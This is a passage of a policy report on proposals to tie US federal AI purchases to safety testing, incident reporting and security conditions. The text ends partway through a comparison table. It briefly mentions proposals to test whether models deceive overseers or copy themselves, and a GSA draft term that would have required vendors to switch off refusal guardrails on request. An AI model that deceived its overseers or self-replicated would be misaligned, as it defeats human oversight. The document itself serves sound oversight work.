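# Proposals to make federal AI contracts conditional on safety testing and frameworks

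## How does the federal government buy AI, and what is a safety condition?

The United States government buys AI from frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several research groups and members of Congress want these purchases to depend on safety measures. A safety condition is any safety, testing, reporting or security requirement that a company must meet to win a federal contract, keep it or be paid under it.

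The government has long used this method in other fields. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the government often makes compliance with its policies a condition of award. In CSET's account, the government's cybersecurity framework became a "de facto standard" for governments and industries worldwide because the government is a major customer of many top companies. CSET recommended the same approach for AI during the Biden administration, after an executive order on AI that President Trump has since rescinded.

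Most proposals ask for some mix of four conditions:

- **Testing before release.** Evaluators outside the developer probe a model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and for weak safeguards before the public can use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's standards agency, already does this under voluntary agreements, and a contract condition would make it a price of selling to the government.
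- **A published safety framework.** This is a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and what those safeguards are. A condition could require the developer to publish one, to follow it, or both.
- **Incident reporting.** The developer must tell the government when something goes seriously wrong, for instance when a model breaks into an outside system or a thief copies it. The contract has to settle what counts as an incident, who receives the report and how fast.
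- **Security standards.** These protect above all the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever copies the weights can run the model. One existing template is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department's scheme for checking contractors' information security.

### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a department wants a chatbot for its staff, and the products on the market run on frontier models. The department will normally follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which divides the process into pre-award, award and post-award phases.

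Before the award, officials define what they need, study the market and write a solicitation, the document that invites offers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agency management, instructs them in an April 2025 memorandum to involve experts on cybersecurity, privacy and law as well as purchasing. This stage is the natural place for a safety condition, since an agency can hardly reject an offer for lacking something that was not in the solicitation. Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024), in *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse*, proposed that agencies work through an "AI Responsibility Questionnaire" while still planning, though their main concerns were bias and redress, not catastrophic misuse. Agencies sometimes acquire AI without going through this stage. GAO describes how the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's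 central buying agency, acquired software for tracking building maintenance and received with it a chatbot that the vendor had added unasked.

Next the department scores the offers, negotiates and picks a winner. At this stage it can give credit for safety work, and it can also test the chatbot. OMB encourages such tests but does not require them. An agency's own trial mostly shows whether the product does the job. Finding out whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid takes skills that few buyers have. Officials on one project at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they struggled to write effective evaluation factors because they lacked technical experts. Tillipman (2026) concludes in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that agencies will rely on a central tester, and cites a March 2026 agreement under which CAISI supports evaluations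 on GSA's AI platform for agencies.

The contracting officer must also make a responsibility determination, a finding that the company is able and trustworthy enough to perform the contract. In Tillipman's reading, the officer may consider the company's participation in government testing as part of this determination if it is relevant to the company's security, controls or performance.

The parties then sign a contract that contains standard clauses. OMB wants AI contracts to cover government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. A duty to report incidents or protect model weights would be another of these clauses. Before anyone can use the chatbot, an official must authorise the agency to operate it, and that official could ask for test results too.

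After that the vendor delivers and sends invoices, and the department monitors the work. This phase is especially important for AI because developers often update and replace their models, so a check at award covers a version that staff may stop using within months. The department can require testing of each new version only if the contract includes a clause for it. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they had used an existing contract to save time, and found that its terms did not let them require the vendor to test after award. The department can let the contract lapse at the end of its term, or terminate it early if the vendor breaches a condition.

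### The forms a condition can take

The same safety duty can enter this process in four legal forms, and the consequences of falling short differ a good deal.

| Form | Example for the chatbot purchase | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility requirement | Only models that CAISI tested before release may compete | The agency cannot award it the contract |
| Evaluation factor | An offer scores higher if the developer takes part in CAISI testing | The offer can still win on price or other merits |
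| Contract clause | The vendor must report serious model incidents within a fixed number of days | The agency can treat it as a breach and may terminate |
| Certification | The vendor signs a statement that the developer follows its published safety framework | A knowingly false statement can bring triple damages under the False Claims Act |

Agencies can combine them. The Department of Energy has done so for the Trump administration's "Unbiased AI Principles", which concern ideological neutrality, not safety. According to Tillipman, the department treats compliance as "material" to eligibility for both award and payment, inserts a clause into its AI contracts, warns that a breach may end the contract, and applies the clause to subcontractors at every tier. An agency could require pre-release testing instead of neutrality and keep the other terms the same.

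Tillipman argues that an evaluation factor is often more powerful at first than the other forms, even though no bidder has to satisfy it, because it changes what vendors do before anyone announces a mandate. Bidders don't know how their rivals will score, so if taking part in government testing is a small burden compared with losing the contract by a few points, the cautious choice is to take part. Once one developer does, the others have a reason to follow. When every serious bidder qualifies, the agency can turn the factor into an eligibility requirement without losing any of them. Similarly, FedRAMP, the government's security authorisation programme for cloud services, began as OMB guidance, quickly became a practical necessity for selling cloud services to agencies, and was eventually written into statute.

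That argument rests on an analogy with cloud and cybersecurity rules, not on measured effects in AI purchasing. It also applies only when vendors compete for a contract, and Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found that agencies awarded a significant number of AI contracts without competition. A sole bidder can't lose a contract to a rival with a higher safety score. The weight of the safety score also matters, because a vendor that expects to win on price can ignore a small bonus for safety.

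### Conditions on the product and conditions on the company

A product-level condition covers the model or service that the agency buys. It might require that CAISI has tested the model behind a chatbot, or that the vendor reports incidents in the agency's deployment. A company-level condition covers the developer's conduct in general, including models that it sells only to private customers or keeps for its own use.

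The severe risks that safety frameworks address do not depend on who the customer is. A model that can plan a cyberattack is just as dangerous when no federal agency uses it, and a developer's strongest model may be one that no agency has bought. Under a product-level condition, a developer could test and secure one government version and change nothing else. A company-level condition would cover the developer's other models too, but it is less closely connected to the purchase. An agency can more easily justify testing its own chatbot than using the chatbot contract to govern a model it will never use.

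Conditions on the models that the government buys can also affect a developer's commercial products. If federal and commercial customers use the same weights, a developer that secures them for the government secures them for everyone else. Testing before release also affects commercial customers, because it has to happen before anyone gets the model. Some product-level rules spread to commercial products because separate versions cost more. Tillipman gives the example of Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into everything than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines. Whether safety testing would spread in the same way depends on how much it costs to keep a separate government model.

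Company-level terms have a precedent in AI purchasing. NSPM-11, a 2026 presidential national security memorandum, directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies, even if those firms are only subcontractors.

### The channels of sale

Agencies often buy a chatbot from a company other than the one that made it, unlike the department in the example so far. OpenAI's products alone reach agencies by several routes. Who signs the contract, and therefore who owes the duty, depends on the route.

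In a direct sale, the developer signs the contract. An agency can also order from the GSA schedule, a catalogue of preapproved vendors whose prices GSA has negotiated. *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, a page from the reseller Carahsoft, listed a ChatGPT bundle that agencies could buy only on the schedule. That offer ended in September 2026. OneGov is GSA's programme of government-wide deals with technology companies. Its current ChatGPT agreement runs to the end of 2028 and, according to GSA, covers direct sales, resellers and cloud marketplaces and includes GSA's AI terms. A condition that GSA writes into such an agreement covers many buyers, so each department does not have to draft its own.

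Agencies can also buy AI through cloud companies. Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI and AWS partner to sell AI to US government*, reported that Amazon Web Services would offer OpenAI's models to agencies for classified and unclassified work. Integrators such as Palantir build a model into a larger system, so the agency contracts for the system and the model's developer is a supplier to the integrator. A safety condition then binds only the contractor, which did not train the model and may have no way to test it, unless the contract also requires the contractor to pass the duty on to the developer. Procurement lawyers call this flowdown.

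The Defense Department also uses other transaction agreements, which are binding but fall outside most of the FAR, so a safety condition that exists only in the FAR would not apply to them. GAO reports that the department signed four of these agreements with leading AI companies in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

### How much money is at stake

Estimates of federal AI spending vary widely with the method. Denford and colleagues searched for new contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and found 1,743 between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2 billion under them, a little under $3 billion a year. Their potential value, if agencies bought everything the contracts allow, was $91.8 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that. GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025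 (interactive dashboard)* (2026) gives about $793 billion for all federal contracts in that year, so contracts with an AI label make up less than half a percent of the total.

GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), a market analysis, counted $5.6 billion in obligations over three fiscal years and growth of only 6%, whereas Denford and colleagues found that obligations rose more than tenfold between their last two counts. Searching contracts by description misses a chatbot included in maintenance software, and it counts the full value of a large contract in which AI plays a small part. Public records are also incomplete because, as the journalist Jack Poulson notes, other transaction agreements do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's spending website. A few billion dollars a year is a reasonable estimate, and only part of it reaches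 frontier developers because large established vendors dominate the contracts.

These sums are small for the developers. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In March, after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, its executives told a court that it stood to lose more than $500 million in expected yearly revenue from the public sector, including over $150 million from existing and expected Defense Department contracts, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. If yearly revenue is twice the first-half figure, the public sector makes up about 1.5% of it and defence about 0.5%. Both percentages are rough, since "public sector" may include state and local buyers, and a company claiming harm has reason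 to estimate high.

Less is public about OpenAI. Bulios' *OpenAI's AWS deal opens a fast lane into the U.S. government*, citing a report by The Information, put the company's Pentagon contract at a few million dollars over 15 months, against estimated 2026 revenue of $30 billion. The ChatGPT agreement also suggests that income is not OpenAI's main reason for selling to the government. It replaces an offer of $1 per agency with half-price usage and no minimum spend, according to Will's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (2026). Palantir, an integrator, depends much more on government contracts, which made up 53.7% of its 2025 revenue according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*.

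A frontier developer could therefore give up federal sales and lose only a small share of its income. The indirect losses could be much larger. Anthropic's executives warned that the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other private customers that depend on the Pentagon. Those customers' payments would not be counted as federal sales. The executives also projected that public-sector business would grow to multiple billions of dollars within five years.

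## What do federal AI contracts require now, and what did the 2025 reversal remove?

A company that sells a chatbot through GSA today must protect the government's data, let the government test the product, and give notice within a week if a change weakens its guardrails. No government-wide rule requires the developer to test the underlying model for dangerous capabilities before release or publish a safety framework. In 2024 the Biden administration told agencies to demand that vendors of general-purpose chatbots provide the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Trump administration withdrew that instruction in April 2025.

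### The Biden-era rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, left the details of federal AI purchasing to OMB, which wrote two memos. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, covered how agencies use AI and set minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to apply the safeguards, and had to stop using any system that fell short unless they had an extension or a waiver.

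OMB memo M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), set out the terms that agencies should put in their contracts when buying AI. It bound agencies rather than companies, so a vendor had a duty only if an agency wrote it into a contract.

For AI that affects rights or safety, the contract had to give the agency enough access and time to test the system in real conditions. Alternatively, the vendor could supply regular test results detailed enough for someone else to verify. Agencies also had to consider asking for information about training data and the model's capabilities and known limitations. "To the greatest extent practicable", they had to require vendors to disclose serious AI incidents within 72 hours, or within a period suited to the severity. Each agency would decide what counted as serious, but Young gave examples such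 as loss of life, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and the failure of an agency's mission. The duty covered only the system the agency had bought, so a developer did not have to report an incident at a private customer.

M-24-18 had a separate set of terms for what it called "general use enterprise-wide generative AI". This meant a chatbot or similar tool that staff in several parts of an agency use for tasks nobody can list in advance. The products of frontier developers mostly fit that description. Contracts for them had to make the vendor document three things:

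- its tests and evaluations, both before deployment and afterwards
- the results of red-teaming, including any by outside testers
- the steps it took to fix the problems that testers found

The documents had to be detailed enough for the agency to follow the reasoning and, where practicable, reproduce the results. OMB encouraged agencies to ask for coverage of nine kinds of risk, from information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to more everyday problems such as made-up answers, privacy and copyright. An agency could accept test documents from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) as part of what the vendor had to provide.

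This is probably the closest that general purchasing rules have come to a safety condition on frontier models, but it required only documentation, and OMB set no threshold that a model had to meet. A vendor with alarming red-team results could comply by giving them to the agency with an account of its fixes, and the agency would then have to decide what to do. Coverage of weapons risks was optional. The terms did not require a safety framework or apply to models that the developer was not selling to the government.

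The red-teaming term was also in effect for only eleven days. It applied to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after the memo of September 24, 2024, and to renewals after the same date. It therefore took effect on March 23, 2025, and OMB rescinded it eleven days later. The terms for AI affecting rights or safety had an earlier deadline and lasted about four months. As a result, there is little evidence on whether vendors would have accepted the testing terms or whether agencies would have read the documents.

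### What the April 2025 memos changed

President Trump rescinded Biden's order and in January 2025 signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. OMB's new director replaced both memos on April 3. The White House (2025) announcement quoted the federal chief information officer's office, which blamed slow AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

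Much of the guidance on agencies' own use of AI survived under new names. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025) merges "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact AI". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. For these uses, agencies must still test the system before deploying it, write an impact assessment, and stop using AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, with a written justification and a public summary, and can exempt small pilots. The Federation of American Scientists finds that the memo has elements similar to the Biden-era guidance, but in a more flexible model that agencies run themselves.

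In M-25-21, "pre-deployment testing" means that an agency tests an application before its own staff rely on it, for example to see whether a tool for sorting benefit claims makes mistakes. If the agency cannot access the model itself, it can send queries and check the answers. By the time the agency runs these tests, the developer may have been selling the model to the public for months. The requirement depends on how the agency uses the model, not on the model's capabilities. Using the most capable model on the market to draft routine emails is not a high-impact use, even if the same model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

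OMB cut more from the purchasing rules. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to renewals since then. The table compares the safety-related contract terms.

| Contract term | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Access for the agency to test the system | Required where the AI affects rights or safety | Required in AI contracts generally, where applicable |
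| Pre-deployment test and red-team results | Required for general-purpose generative AI in wide use | Dropped |
| Coverage of weapons-related and other listed risks | Encouraged for the same products | Dropped |
| Reports of serious AI incidents | Within 72 hours or as severity demands, where practicable | Dropped |
| Performance standards before a new version goes live | Agencies should consider them | OMB encourages agencies to require them |
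| Notice before the vendor adds new AI features | Agencies should require it | Agencies should consider it, where relevant |
| Agency's freedom to disclose test results | Contract must not prevent disclosure | Contract must not prevent internal disclosure |

The reversal broadened some testing requirements, as the first row shows. Under M-25-22, contracts must let an agency regularly monitor and evaluate performance and risks, using test data that the vendor has not seen. This requirement no longer depends on whether the AI affects rights or safety. Agencies must also test the products on offer before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". M-25-22 keeps the protections against dependence on one vendor and the ban on training commercial models with non-public agency data unless the agency agrees. It adds a policy of buying American AI.

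Under the 2024 terms that were removed, agencies would have received the findings from a developer's own testing, which takes months and draws on experts and access that no agency has. Under the current terms, an agency has to rely mostly on its own tests of the product. The removed incident-reporting term also covered events that the vendor would usually see first.

Agencies can still ask for either. Vought left officials' existing authorities in place and encouraged agencies to seek documentation that makes a system's workings more transparent. But a contracting team now has to think of the request and have the expertise to write it, and GAO's interviews suggest that many teams lack it.

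### A condition about ideology

Three months after OMB dropped the red-teaming term, President Trump imposed a different condition on AI purchases through Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, defined them. A model would have to be truthful when users ask for facts and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It would also have to be "a neutral, nonpartisan tool" that does not skew its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

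In its follow-up memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, OMB told agencies to write the principles into their contracts for large language models. It also told them to collect documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and a model card, which summarizes how the developer built and tested the model. The Energy Department's clause goes further by tying payment to compliance.

The order shows that a president can attach conditions to AI purchases within months and without a new statute, and that those conditions need not concern safety. It also carried a stiffer penalty than anything in the 2024 memos. Under GSA's draft, if the agency terminated a contract because the vendor had breached the principles, the vendor would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing its system. The draft did not impose this charge for breaching its terms on security incidents or weakened guardrails.

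The neutrality principles have been difficult to turn into contract language. After GSA removed most of them from its final clause at the end of September 2026, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change and called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). A safety condition could be just as difficult to write, because a contract that demands a "safe" model without an agreed test gives the vendor no more guidance than one that demands a neutral model.

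### GSA's clause: the March 2026 draft

GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is the most detailed set of AI terms in civilian purchasing. GSA meant to add it to its schedule contracts. GSA released the first draft on March 6, 2026, shortly after what the law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". That dispute was partly about whether a developer may restrict what the government does with its model.

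Two terms in GSA's draft would have settled the question in the government's favour. The vendor had to license its system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse to produce an output because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that the second term did not require retraining a model or altering its weights. Apparently, a developer could therefore have kept refusals it had trained into the model, but would have had to lift any added filters and usage rules that conflicted with the terms.

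Civil-liberties groups objected to both terms. The EFF, a digital-rights organisation that filed comments with the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Protect Democracy Project and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called the licence term the most egregious part of the draft. It argued that "lawful" offers weak protection because the government interprets the law loosely, finds loopholes that permit surveillance, and has been willing to spy illegally. It read the no-refusal term as an order to disable any guardrail that interfered with a government request. The EFF overlooked GSA's exception for model weights, but its reading is fair for the other layers of protection. The draft also reversed the earlier policy. In 2024 Young had told agencies to consider requiring safeguards against misuse by their own staff, such as a system that refuses prompts for prohibited outputs.

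The draft contained some terms that a safety advocate might want. Vendors had to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially reduced safety guardrails. They also had to report security incidents within 72 hours and make reasonable efforts to give the government 30 days with a major new model before retiring the old one. GSA could run its own tests at any time without revealing them. Oddly, the draft required vendors to report weakened guardrails but also to switch some off on request.

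Industry complained mostly about cost, ownership and scope. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *AI for Government* (2026) that the clause would override a vendor's commercial terms, including those the government had already accepted. The clause would also give the government ownership of anything a vendor customised for it, ban AI components from foreign companies, and make the contractor answerable for the conduct of AI suppliers that might not be its subcontractors. It would cover AI that a contractor merely used while doing other work.

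### From the June draft to the October clause

GSA published a second draft on June 17 under a narrower title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". It now covered only large language models and excluded purchases in which the language model was incidental. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called this an important concession but expected contractors to test the limits of "incidental". According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA also capped the vendor's liability for removal costs, protected trade secrets from the documentation duties, and promised written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating a contract for cause.

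The Professional Services Council (PSC), a contractors' association, welcomed a narrower licence for the government and softer treatment of foreign ownership. But it still wanted a clearer scope and a phased start, and said that developers of open-weight models could not meet some of the duties the clause passed down to suppliers (PSC, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that doesn't require formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, and it remains policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation after another round of public comment.

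*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and that some of its changes follow them closely. The clause now applies only when the government is buying AI, not when a contractor uses it internally. GSA dropped the bar on "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively. GSA limited liability for removal costs to 25% of the value of the affected order. It also tied subcontractors' duties to whether they handle government data, as the chipmaker Nvidia had asked, and eased some terms for fully open models.

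Four duties or powers in the final clause bear on safety. One allows but does not require the government to run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors" of its choosing. In principle, an agency could use these assessments to look for dangerous capabilities, though the product would already be in use by then.

The contractor must also notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that reduces safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes the model perform worse. This gives the government useful information that a developer might otherwise keep to itself. But this duty does not require the contractor to get approval for the change, so a developer could weaken a safeguard and report it a week later, while agency staff used the altered model in the meantime.

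A contractor that materially violates the clause has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The 2024 incident-reporting term set the same period, but OMB wanted notice of harm that the AI caused, whether or not the vendor had broken a rule. GSA's notice depends on a violation of the clause, which is mainly about government data, so this duty would not apply if a model caused serious harm without one.

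Finally, the government can suspend use of the model "at any time". Will notes that the June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed its performance problems. An agency that learns of a safety problem can now stop using the product at once, without first proving a breach. It can also do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

The clause does not require the developer or CAISI to test a model before release, or the developer to publish or follow a safety framework. Government testing of frontier models before release remains voluntary, including under a separate executive order of June 2026. The clause sets conditions on the product an agency is buying and barely addresses how the developer trains, tests or guards its models in general.

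Reactions were more favorable than in March, but the groups that had objected on civil-liberties grounds still saw risks. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries told Will that the shorter clause left less room for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the EFF did not object to testing for bias, but said that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. The phrase appears in the same list as "safety", and the government decides what both terms mean.

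### National security purchases

OMB's memos do not cover AI in national security systems, and the Defense Department accounts for nearly all the potential value of the AI contracts that Denford and colleagues counted. The main presidential instruction on national security AI is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that it gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to update their purchasing to ensure "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors".

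NSPM-11 also contains the termination rule for firms whose pattern of conduct conflicts with its AI policies. The two instructions reinforce each other, because a department that uses several models can more easily drop one. That would help a government that wanted to require safety testing, but the standard in NSPM-11 is the administration's own policy on military and intelligence use of AI. A developer that limits what the armed forces may do with its model could be at greater risk of losing its contract than one that tests carelessly.

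Congress has asked for more deliberate checks. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing and security. The framework is due in June 2027, eight months after the deadline for faster onboarding, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how the department would reconcile the two schedules. They quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

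## What have think tanks and advocacy groups proposed?

In a May 11 letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked President Trump to deny a frontier developer federal contracts until the government had evaluated its new models and cleared them for release. Current contracts have no such condition. Earlier proposals mostly concerned the AI systems that agencies buy or that federal contractors use on their own staff. The groups agree that the government should use its purchasing power, but they differ on whether to judge a product or a company, whether a developer must pass a test or only take it, and whether an executive order is enough.

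### The ARI letter

The White House was then reportedly planning to screen frontier models before release. Godoy's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported that the plan was a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker. ARI welcomed the plan and proposed how to carry it out.

The review would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, and any frontier developer with AI revenue of at least $500 million a year. Affiliates' spending and revenue would be combined, so a company could not avoid review by splitting itself up. ARI based its thresholds on developers rather than models because a model's abilities depend partly on the software around it and the computing power behind it, and a threshold based on the model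 alone could soon be out of date. Small developers would be exempt. The largest far exceed the thresholds. Anthropic, for example, took in more than 30 times the revenue threshold in the first half of 2026 alone.

Developers would have to submit new models for tests of two kinds of dangerous capability. The White House already planned to examine the first, skill at cyberattacks. ARI added capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, citing a 2025 study that found widespread safety gaps in ten language models. ARI also suggested that the government consider whether models deceive their overseers, copy themselves or carry out AI research. CAISI would develop the test methods and at least advise on the reviews, perhaps with help from the national laboratories. ARI did not say in the letter which office would make the final decision.

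A developer would have to complete the evaluation and receive "a greenlight for release" to win a federal contract. ARI also wanted the government to demand reports on cyber and CBRNE risks under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require information from industry for national defence. Companies would have to report even without a federal contract. Later, Congress would create an enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could fine companies and refer serious violations to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission.

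ARI argued that testing before release is not enough, because unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos in April. It therefore wanted developers to report security incidents whether or not they had released the model, so that the government would also learn of near misses. The proposed duty is broader than OMB's 2024 reporting term, but ARI set no deadline for reporting.

A government that can withhold approval can use that power to pressure a company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, grew out of the company's refusal to allow domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *ARI Warns GSA Any Lawful Use AI Procurement Stipulation Poses Grave Risks*, had criticised the licence term that GSA drafted during that dispute. In its May letter, the group proposed that reviewers from a government body step aside while that body is in litigation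 or a contract dispute with the developer, or is taking enforcement action against it.

Such a rule would have kept Pentagon staff out of a review of Anthropic's models. It would work less well in a dispute with the Commerce Department, because it could remove CAISI's staff, who have the most experience with these tests. It also would not stop a president from pressuring the remaining reviewers. ARI also proposed a public catalogue of test methods and findings, and audits by GAO, which would at least make a biased decision easier to detect.

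The executive order that President Trump signed in June made the review voluntary and disclaimed any licensing regime. According to Tillipman, the loudest objection to the draft was that it would slow American developers in the race with China, and some critics feared that voluntary review would lead to licensing. These critics were objecting to the order, but both objections apply more strongly to ARI's plan, which makes approval compulsory for anyone who wants to sell to the government. The thresholds in ARI's letter partly address the first objection by exempting small firms, but they still cover the leading developers, which are the ones competing with China. As for the second objection, ARI accepts compulsion because it thinks frontier models have become too important to national security to leave testing to developers' discretion.

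ARI has since proposed that companies disclose how they use AI internally to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the October proposal in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

### Earlier proposals

Schoemaker's *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (2024), the CSET report that recommended copying federal cybersecurity rules, proposes duties for companies that supply AI to the government, with stricter duties for riskier systems. Schoemaker, a US Air Force major, pointed out that OMB's minimum rules at the time treated an AI-enabled sorting arm on an assembly line the same as an AI-enabled missile seeker. The duties would come from a mandatory version of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the standards agency NIST. Suppliers would also have to report AI incidents.

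Schoemaker uses evidence from cybersecurity to warn against taking suppliers at their word. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed to comply on the basis of their own assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. However, the Defense Department estimated that an outside assessment and certification would cost a company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. Schoemaker would therefore reserve outside audits for high-risk systems.

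Some critics of the cybersecurity scheme also objected to private auditors. Frank Kendall, who later became Air Force secretary, argued that they would take over the government's job of deciding who is qualified to bid. To address this objection, Schoemaker proposed letting outside auditors do the assessment and leaving the final decision to the government.

*The White House*, a 2024 report chapter by the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, instead proposed conditions for federal contractors that use AI to manage staff. Federal contractors employ one in five American workers. To address concerns about discrimination, pay and workplace safety, they would have to test these tools before deploying them and monitor the tools afterwards. The chapter is relevant here mainly for its legal theory, which would also support other conditions, and for its view that the Defense Production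 Act may offer the government its best chance to look inside AI models.

By March 2025 the testing terms in OMB's 2024 memo were themselves at risk. The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Letter to OMB Supports AI Testing in Government Procurement* (2025), urged OMB to keep and improve them, with tests for five risks:

- how often a model makes things up
- whether it obeys human commands
- whether it withstands outside attack
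- whether it has dangerous capabilities
- whether it protects classified data

The US AI Safety Institute would coordinate testing across agencies. The letter's list covers both ordinary product quality and the severe risks that concern ARI. A buyer has an obvious reason to care about product quality, which may make the whole proposal easier to justify as purchasing policy.

In the same weeks, EPIC (2025), a privacy group, also joined more than a dozen organisations in asking OMB to preserve the minimum safeguards for agencies' own use of AI. The software industry association BSA (2025) asked OMB to keep removing barriers to adoption. OMB dropped the red-teaming term 17 days after the Center for AI Policy sent its letter.

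The Federation of American Scientists' proposals in this period focused less on binding vendors. *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition* called for a GSA website, modeled on a Brazilian platform, that would lead officials through existing rules step by step. The site would help contracting teams that struggle to write evaluation factors, but it would not impose new duties on developers. In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation urged the Defense Department to make safety benchmarks a formal part of its testing, partly to screen out weak systems before buying them.

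### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent checks of AI companies, recommends that governments require an audit before they buy AI, especially in health and defence. The contract would specify how much assurance the audit must provide, which risks it must cover and what accreditation the auditor needs. Governments would also require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. In theory, insurers and customers would prefer audited models once they know who bears a loss. A non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would set standards for AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

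An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to developers, with money from an opt-in industry fee. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses the voluntary review under the June order, in which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models and government agencies to make the final decision. It acknowledges that another assessor adds time and expense, but says these centres already have the staff, secure facilities and defence contracts.

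The table compares five of the proposals.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duty | Who judges | If the company falls short | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Frontier developers above a spending or revenue threshold | Evaluation before release; incident reports | CAISI at least advises; final decision-maker left open | No federal contracts; fines later | Executive order, then statute; Defense Production Act for reports |
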